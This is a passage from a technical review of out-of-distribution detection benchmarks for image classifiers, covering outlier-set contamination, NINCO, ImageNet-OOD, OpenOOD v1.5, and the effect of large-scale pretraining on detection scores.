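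A better score brings only limited gains for a network trained from scratch on a small dataset. On CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10, the relative Mahalanobis score on Ren and colleagues' Wide ResNet was less than a point better than MSP. Winkens and colleagues' contrastive network and OpenHybrid, both from 2020, achieved larger gains by changing the training. Methods from that time are still relevant to a laboratory that has only a few thousand labelled images from an unusual sensor, because it is in much the same position as the researchers of 2020.

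Such a laboratory can try two cheaper options first. It can pretrain on its own unlabelled data, as Fort and colleagues did with DNA, or train an ordinary classifier more carefully, which was enough to match a specialised method in Vaze and colleagues' open-set tests.

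## How pretrained models perform on harder tests

Most tests since 2021 use full-size photographs instead of the small CIFAR images, with the 1,000 ImageNet classes as in-distribution data and pictures of other things as outliers. Pretraining on more than those 1,000 classes usually helps on these tests too, but the best pretrained detectors still accept between a sixth and two thirds of the harder outliers as in-distribution.

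### Known objects in the outlier sets

Outliers for a 1,000-class classifier are hard to collect because those classes cover much of what people photograph. Vaze and colleagues chose the outlier classes for their ImageNet tests by their distance from the known classes in WordNet. The harder half of those tests is now called SSB-hard, after the Semantic Shift Benchmark. Choosing classes by WordNet distance did not reliably prevent overlap with the known classes. The benchmark treats "rainbow lorikeet" as an outlier class, although "lorikeet" is one of the 1,000.

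Bitterwolf and colleagues checked 400 random images from each commonly used outlier set for ImageNet objects. They found them in 59.5% of the sample from Places, a set of scene photographs, 41.6% of SSB-hard, 25.6% of Textures and 20.2% of ImageNet-O, a set of pictures that a ResNet-50 had misclassified as known classes with high confidence. Only two sets were nearly free of ImageNet objects, OpenImage-O at 4.9% and a selection of plant photographs from iNaturalist at 2.5%. Some of the overlap is in the class names, such as "hayfield" in Places and "hay" in ImageNet. The rest is accidental. For example, a picture that Textures labels "striped" may show a zebra, and a picture of the sky may include a plane.

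Outlier images that contain ImageNet objects penalise good classifiers. One photograph shows an almost empty desert road with a pole beside it, and ImageNet has a class for poles. A strong ViT confidently recognises the pole, and the benchmark counts this as an error. A ResNet-50 that misses the pole has low confidence and gets credit for rejecting the image. When Bitterwolf and colleagues removed the contaminated images from their Species sample, the share of outliers that a ViT accepted fell by 33.2 percentage points with the Mahalanobis score and by 25.6 with MSP. On Places, it fell by 26.3 and 19.6 points. Contamination had therefore hidden about seven points of the Mahalanobis score's advantage over MSP on each set.

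The known objects in these outlier sets also limit how few of their images a flawless detector can accept. Suppose a threshold accepts 95% of in-distribution images, and outlier-set images of known objects score like in-distribution images. A flawless detector would then accept 95% of the 59.5% of Places images that contain known objects, or 56.5% of Places. A much lower published figure on Places means that the detector is rejecting many images that contain known objects.

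### NINCO

Bitterwolf and colleagues built NINCO (No ImageNet Class Objects) as a replacement. It has 5,879 images in 64 classes. More than half of the classes come from Species, and the others include dishes of food, nursing-home objects and scenes. The researchers checked each class against WordNet definitions, species records and Wikipedia. They then inspected every image alongside a ViT's top five guesses, which served as a reminder of the 1,000 known classes, and dropped any image they were unsure about.

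Under the strict rule for outliers, a species doesn't qualify if any ImageNet label covers it. ImageNet's orangutan class has the scientific name of the Bornean species, but one of its labels is simply "orangutan", so the Sumatran orangutan is not an outlier. The northern elephant seal qualifies because, unlike the sea lions in ImageNet, it has no external ears.

Bitterwolf and colleagues then combined eleven detection scores with 26 ImageNet classifiers. For each of the 64 classes, they measured FPR95, the share of outliers that a detector accepts when it accepts 95% of in-distribution images, and averaged the results. The table gives selected averages in per cent. "None" means that the network trained only on the 1,000 ImageNet classes, and JFT is the large collection of web images that Tran and colleagues also used.

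| Network | Extra pretraining | ImageNet accuracy | MSP | Mahalanobis | Relative Mahalanobis | Best of eleven scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B (384 pixels) | ImageNet-21k | 86.0 | 51.9 | 27.5 | 31.2 | 27.5 |
| ViT-B (384 pixels) | none | 81.1 | 69.5 | 60.0 | 57.1 | 57.1 |
| DeiT3-B (384 pixels) | ImageNet-21k | 86.7 | 61.8 | 53.9 | 48.8 | 47.7 |
| DeiT3-B (384 pixels) | none | 85.1 | 67.3 | 64.0 | 59.4 | 56.9 |
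| Swin V2-B | ImageNet-21k | 86.3 | 51.1 | 62.8 | 53.8 | 37.4 |
| Swin V2-B | none | 84.6 | 69.9 | 63.9 | 60.0 | 60.0 |
| BiT | ImageNet-21k | 82.3 | 67.8 | 50.0 | 45.1 | 40.7 |
| BiT | none | 78.0 | 78.8 | 83.5 | 64.1 | 64.1 |
| EfficientNet-B7 | JFT | 86.8 | 63.2 | 87.4 | 68.7 | 55.7 |
| EfficientNet-B7 | none | 84.9 | 66.8 | 68.1 | 54.6 | 53.7 |
| ViT-B (384 pixels) | CLIP | 86.2 | 64.9 | 55.7 | 53.7 | 53.7 |
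| ViT-B (384 pixels) | CLIP, then ImageNet-12k | 87.0 | 48.8 | 57.7 | 48.4 | 39.1 |
| ResNet-50 | none | 80.4 | 72.4 | 85.9 | 69.5 | 62.1 |

The 2021 result holds up well on NINCO. The ViT pretrained on ImageNet-21k has an average AUROC of 95.0% with the Mahalanobis score, almost the same as Fort and colleagues' 95.5% for a ViT-B/16 on CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10. The same design without the extra pretraining reaches 87.3% at best. With the best score for each network, the nine networks pretrained on ImageNet-21k accepted between 27.5% and 53.2% of the outliers, compared with 53.7% to 64.1% for the twelve trained only on ImageNet. A team that had to choose a score in advance, without NINCO to guide it, would do somewhat worse than these figures.

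The training recipe matters about as much as the data. DeiT3-B has the same design and pretraining images as ViT-B and is slightly more accurate. Yet with the best detection score for each model, DeiT3-B accepts 47.7% of the outliers and ViT-B accepts 27.5%. Pretraining on JFT made the EfficientNet two points more accurate but no better at detecting outliers. BiT is less accurate than several networks trained only on ImageNet, but when it is pretrained on ImageNet-21k and uses ViM, a score that combines the logits with the embedding, it detects outliers better than all of them.

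No score is best on every network. The plain Mahalanobis score gives the best result in the study but does worse than MSP on 11 of the 26 networks. The relative version beats MSP on 22 of the 26, so it is the safer choice for a team that can't test its detector on suitable outliers.

The remaining errors are uneven, and most people would make some of them. For example, the best detector accepted 91% of the cat-faced spiders, which look like ImageNet's barn spider. But it also accepted 84% of the doughnuts, which the network classifies as bagels, and 73% of the chicken quesadillas, which it classifies as burritos, and most people would not make those mistakes. An average over 64 classes hides failures like these, and Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend publishing the result for every class.

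### Blank images

The same study included 17 sets of 400 synthetic images each, such as plain black, plain white or random noise, similar to those that Müller and Hein used later. Bitterwolf and colleagues call these sets unit tests, after the small checks that programmers run on software. A detector fails a test if it accepts more than 10% of the images as in-distribution.

Scores that work well on photographs often failed. On a ConvNeXt pretrained on ImageNet-21k, the Mahalanobis score accepted every black, white and grey image, while MSP accepted none. ViM, the Mahalanobis score and the relative Mahalanobis score each failed several tests on at least 21 of the 26 networks. Even on the best ViT, ViM accepted every white image and 46% of the grey ones. Two scores that use only the angle between an embedding and the class means did better, failing several tests on 7 of the 26 networks.

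A covered lens or a dead camera produces this kind of image, so the failures matter in practice. Pretraining reduced them but did not eliminate them. The ViT pretrained on ImageNet-21k, with the Mahalanobis score, accepted none of the images in the seven tests that Bitterwolf and colleagues singled out as examples, and it also had the best results on photographs.

### New classes and new styles

A detector can reject an image because it shows something new (a semantic shift) or because it looks different, for instance because it is a drawing (a covariate shift). If an outlier set comes from a different source than ImageNet, the two shifts are mixed together, and a detector may score well by responding to the difference in source.

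In *ImageNet-OOD*, Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) tried to isolate the semantic part. They took their outliers from ImageNet-21k, whose pictures were collected in the same way as those in the 1,000 known classes. They removed every known class and its broader and narrower categories in WordNet. For example, they removed "frozen dessert" because ice cream is a known class. They also removed all living things because WordNet categorizes them inconsistently. "Herbivore", for example, contains pictures of cattle but has no link to the cattle class.

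Another step dealt with classes that are new only in a narrow sense. A classifier trained on dogs and vehicles might have learned to tell animals from vehicles, in which case a cat is arguably a familiar animal. The researchers therefore widened each known class to the most general category that still separates it from the other known classes, and excluded everything in that category. They then spent 20 hours choosing classes that a person can tell apart from the known ones, and 6 more removing mislabelled images. The resulting set has 31,807 images in 637 classes. It contains no animals or plants, which make up much of NINCO, so the two sets test different things.

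Yang and colleagues tested nine scores on 13 convolutional networks trained only on ImageNet. The table gives average AUROCs in per cent for some of these scores. In the last column, ImageNet-R (known classes in unusual styles) is the in-distribution set and ImageNet-OOD is the outlier set.

| Score | ImageNet vs OpenImage-O | ImageNet vs ImageNet-OOD | ImageNet-R vs ImageNet-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
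| MSP | 84.6 | 79.8 | 48.0 |
| MaxLogit | 87.9 | 80.5 | 40.4 |
| ViM | 88.9 | 79.8 | 35.9 |
| ASH-B | 90.1 | 79.5 | 46.2 |
| Mahalanobis | 76.0 | 64.8 | 37.8 |

ASH-B, which alters the embedding before computing the logits, beats MSP by 5.5 points on OpenImage-O but is slightly worse on ImageNet-OOD. None of the nine scores beats MSP on ImageNet-OOD by as much as a point. In the last column every score is below 50%, which means the detectors tended to rate unusual pictures of known things as more likely to be out-of-distribution than ordinary pictures of new things. MSP was the least affected.

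In one example, a ResNet-50 correctly classified a photograph of an ostrich, and MSP and three newer scores all rated the photograph as more familiar than 99% of ImageNet-OOD. After zooming in on the ostrich, the classifier was 98% confident in the right answer. MSP still rated the image as more familiar than 95.3% of the outliers, but ViM now rated it as more familiar than only 61.6% of them.

The sensitivity to style comes partly from the scores themselves. Yang and colleagues also ran them on networks with random weights. These networks have not learned which images are familiar, so a sound detector should perform at chance. The scores did perform at chance on ImageNet-OOD, but blurred images scored as outliers and noisy ones as in-distribution.

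They also found that MaxLogit's small gain over MSP on ImageNet-OOD comes from giving higher scores to known images that the classifier gets wrong. The two scores rank the outliers almost identically. A team that wants to catch its classifier's mistakes as well as new classes would want those misclassified images to get lower scores, and on that combined task MSP beat MaxLogit by 86.9% to 84.1%.

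None of the 13 networks had extra pretraining, so this study can't show whether pretraining reduces the sensitivity to style. Li and colleagues' scaling experiments on the same outliers suggest that larger, better-trained networks help detect the new classes.

### OpenOOD v1.5

Detectors are hard to compare across papers because the papers use different outliers, networks and tuning. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) runs 40 methods on the same tests. It tunes adjustable settings on a separate set of outliers, whose classes never appear in the test. Methods that train on outliers use a third set of classes. In the first version of OpenOOD, the training outliers shared classes with the test outliers, which turned detection into ordinary supervised classification.

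For ImageNet, this benchmark's near-OOD score is the average of the scores on SSB-hard and NINCO. Zhang and colleagues sorted the ImageNet outlier sets into near and far by how hard they were to detect, because ImageNet's 1,000 varied classes leave no obvious way to sort them by meaning. The table gives AUROC in per cent for ResNet-18s on the three smaller datasets and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, all without extra pretraining.

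| Method | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-100, near | ImageNet-200, near | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 88.0 | 80.3 | 83.3 | 76.0 | 85.2 |
| MaxLogit | 87.5 | 81.1 | 82.9 | 76.5 | 89.6 |
| Mahalanobis | 84.2 | 58.7 | 61.9 | 55.4 | 74.3 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 89.8 | 80.2 | 82.6 | 77.0 | 86.4 |
| ViM | 88.7 | 75.0 | 78.7 | 72.1 | 92.7 |
| Rotation prediction (special training) | 92.7 | 76.4 | 81.6 | 76.5 | 90.0 |
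| Outlier exposure | 94.8 | 88.3 | 84.8 | not tested | not tested |

OpenOOD and NINCO define FPR95 in opposite ways, so their FPR95 figures can't be compared directly. OpenOOD's is the share of known images that a detector flags when it catches 95% of the outliers, while NINCO's is the share of outliers that it misses when it accepts 95% of the known images.

The Mahalanobis score, which worked best on Fort and colleagues' ViT, is close to chance on this ResNet-50. Outlier exposure does well on CIFAR-100, where its training outliers resemble Tiny ImageNet, one of the two near-OOD test sets. Special training helps mostly on the small datasets. On ImageNet, the best result came from ASH on a network trained with AugMix, a form of data augmentation. This combination reached a near-OOD AUROC of 82.2%, compared with 76.0% for MSP, and a far-OOD AUROC of 96.1%.

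Part of the gap between near and far comes from the contaminated outliers. If the pictures of known objects score like ordinary in-distribution images, a perfect detector would reach an AUROC of about

$$0.584\times 100\%+0.416\times 50\%=79.2\%$$

on SSB-hard, and about 90% on the average of SSB-hard and NINCO. The real limit may be a little higher, because OpenOOD uses 980 of SSB-hard's 1,000 classes and because networks often fail to notice the known object. The 82.2% is still well short of it.

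Zhang and colleagues also compared a ResNet-50, a ViT-B/16 and a small Swin Transformer, all trained only on ImageNet. Fort and colleagues' paper lacks this comparison. The transformers classified about 81% of ImageNet images correctly and the ResNet 76%, but the transformers were no better at detecting outliers overall. Some scores did much worse on them, including ASH, which researchers designed with convolutional networks in mind. The relative Mahalanobis score suited the transformers better. A ViT-B trained only on ImageNet is also unremarkable on NINCO. ViTs seem to get any advantage in near-OOD detection from large-scale pretraining with the right recipe.

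Another test, full-spectrum detection, expands the in-distribution set with artificially corrupted images, images in unusual styles and a newly collected version of ImageNet. These images show known classes, so a good detector should still accept them. The near-OOD AUROC of most methods fell by more than ten points, and MSP on the ResNet-50 fell from 76.0% to 60.8%. Data augmentation recovered some of the loss, with a best result of 69.7%. These results agree with what Yang and colleagues found about style, and they suggest that clean benchmarks overstate how well detectors will work on images taken in bad weather or with cheap cameras.

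Detectors also have to withstand deliberate attempts to fool them. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2023 finding by Inkawhich and others that adversarial attacks can easily defeat existing detectors and that adding a detector gives an attacker one more component to target.

### CLIP and DINOv2 without fine-tuning

OpenOOD v1.5 also ran a preliminary test of CLIP and DINOv2, comparing ViTs of the same size. CLIP classified images from the class names alone. DINOv2 can't do this, so Zhang and colleagues trained a linear classifier on its fixed embeddings. CLIP detected far outliers much better than an ordinary ImageNet classifier did, but there was no clear difference on near ones. DINOv2 was better on both. Zhang and colleagues cautioned against drawing strong conclusions from CLIP's result, because few existing scores work with the model.

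CLIP's results are clearer on NINCO, where two CLIP networks using only the class names did worse than most networks trained only on ImageNet. The larger one accepted at least 67.1% of the outliers, and the smaller one at least 79.1%.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, compared six pretrained networks of the same size with no fine-tuning. With DINOv2, they scored each image by the distance from its embedding to its nearest neighbours among the training images, a method known as KNN. With ImageNet as the known classes, DINOv2 accepted an average of 29.3% of the outliers across four older test sets, the lowest rate of the six. SigLIP, a relative of CLIP, accepted 54.2%. In the NINCO study, KNN did worse than MSP on the ViTs pretrained on ImageNet-21k, so its success here depends on DINOv2.

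Zhao and colleagues' most informative test uses photographs from OpenImages. They picked 1,000 classes as known and another 1,000 at random as outliers, then made a harder outlier set from classes in the same broad categories as the known ones. The table gives FPR95 in per cent. The paper doesn't define this measure, but it is presumably the share of outliers accepted as known, since the detectors give high scores to known images.

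| Network and score | Random classes | Related classes |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-trained network, MSP | 58.2 | 72.4 |
| ImageNet-trained network, KNN | 15.0 | 33.2 |
| CLIP, MSP | 43.2 | 62.2 |
| CLIP, LSN (learned negative prompts) | 9.9 | 29.9 |
| DINOv2, MSP | 31.4 | 54.3 |
| DINOv2, KNN | 8.2 | 17.2 |

The errors of the three better detectors at least double when the new classes are related to the training classes. Replacing MSP with a better score helps more than replacing the ImageNet-trained network with DINOv2, but doing both works best. Zhao and colleagues suggest that CLIP lags on related classes because captions describe the whole picture, so training on them does little to make the network keep fine detail.

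One of their results is hard to believe and needs an independent check. They report that DINOv2 with KNN accepted only 8.9% of the outliers on average over ImageNet-O and NINCO, the two sets they chose as especially hard. About a fifth of the images in ImageNet-O contain known objects, so even a perfect detector would accept about 19% of that set and average nearly 10% over the two. No other published result on NINCO is close to perfect, and the same detector accepted 35.3% of Textures, which is supposed to be easier.

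Fine-tuning DINOv2 on ImageNet had surprisingly little effect. It changed the average over the four older sets from 29.3% to 28.3%, and results on three of the four got slightly worse. Fort and colleagues, and Müller and Hein, had found fine-tuning essential for networks pretrained on ImageNet-21k. Zhao and colleagues argue that with 1,000 known classes, the boundary between known and unknown is too complicated for a network to learn from the ImageNet images alone.

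Their remedy divides the known classes into groups, first by WordNet category and then by similarity of embeddings. Each group gets its own copy of the network's last block, and a small router sends each image to one copy. Each copy learns to recognise the classes in its group and to put everything else in one extra class. Seven groups worked best. They also added a version of mixup, which blends pairs of training images, with gentler blending for classes the network already recognises well. Grouping alone cut the average FPR95 from 29.3% to 22.6%, mixup alone cut it to 23.9%, and the two together cut it to 17.0%.

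That 12-point gain from specialised training, on top of one of the best backbones available, counts against the view that such training is obsolete. The four test sets weaken this evidence. The method accepted only 24.3% of Places, but if that is the selection Bitterwolf and colleagues examined, a detector that recognised every known object would have accepted more than half of it. Some of the improvement may therefore come from rejecting pictures that belong to the known classes, and repeating the test on NINCO would show how much.

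### Mistakes in ImageNet as outliers

The newest of these tests takes its outliers from ImageNet itself. A recent project, ReImageNet, relabelled all 50,000 validation images and could not assign 2,597 of them to any of the 1,000 classes. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, researchers at the Czech Technical University in Prague searched those 2,597 images for ones that clearly show something outside those classes, such as a Denison barb, a small fish, labelled "electric ray".

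Two annotators judged each image separately, using a description from GPT-5.4, a reverse image search and lists of easily confused classes. A third joined when they disagreed. The annotators agreed on a specific label outside the 1,000 classes for 655 images, covering 522 different things. Another 962 images showed one of the 1,000 classes, and the annotators could not settle the remaining 980.

The Prague researchers tested eight classifiers with 21 scores, using FPR95 in the same sense as NINCO. ResNet-50, trained only on ImageNet, did worst, accepting 80.2% of the out-of-distribution images even with its best score. DINOv3-7B, which has 7 billion parameters and learned from 1.7 billion images without labels, did best. It accepted 64.4% with a linear classifier on its fixed embeddings and the relative version of Müller and Hein's normalised Mahalanobis score. No combination in the study,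 which also covered eight image-text networks, got below 51%. A Mahalanobis-type score was best for six of the eight classifiers, but where the researchers report its lead over the next-best score, it is only two or three points. With 655 images, sampling error alone is about four points either way.

The table shows these results alongside those from the other tests that compare networks with and without large-scale pretraining. Each figure is the percentage of outliers accepted when the detector accepts 95% of in-distribution images, though this is inferred for OpenImages. The ImageNet-OOD figures come from Li and colleagues' scaling experiments.

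| Test | Trained on ImageNet only | With large-scale pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| NINCO | 62.1 (ResNet-50, best score) | 27.5 (ViT-B on ImageNet-21k, Mahalanobis) |
| OpenImages, related classes | 33.2 (KNN) | 17.2 (DINOv2, KNN) |
| ImageNet-OOD | 83.2 (ResNet-18, MSP) | 56.2 (largest DINOv2, MSP) |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 80.2 (ResNet-50, best score) | 64.4 (DINOv3-7B, relative normalised Mahalanobis) |

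Pretraining removes more than half of the errors on NINCO but only a fifth of them on Fi-ImageNet-1k, even though the DINOv3 network is far larger than the ViT-B. The pretrained networks are bigger than their counterparts in at least three of the rows, so size accounts for some of the difference. Results on NINCO have continued to improve. The Prague researchers report that the error rate of EVA02-L, another large pretrained ViT, was 3.8 times as high on their images as on NINCO. Since each classifier's lowest error rate on their images was between 64.4% and 80.2%, EVA02-L must wrongly accept roughly 17% to 21% of NINCO images.

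Detectors have very high error rates on *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, but they may still be as good as an attentive person without a search engine. Its images are in the validation set because the people who built ImageNet mistook them for members of a known class. More than half show a close relative of that class, such as another breed of the same animal. The annotators needed a search engine to be sure that the images didn't belong.

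ImageNet's training images went through the same collection process. If they contain such mistakes at the same rate, 655 in 50,000, then about 16,000 of the 1.2 million training images show things outside the 1,000 classes but carry a known label. A classifier trained on them would learn to assign some outliers to known classes. Detectors that compare an image with the training data, as the Mahalanobis score does, would then rate many of the Prague outliers as in-distribution, because the training set contains similar images.
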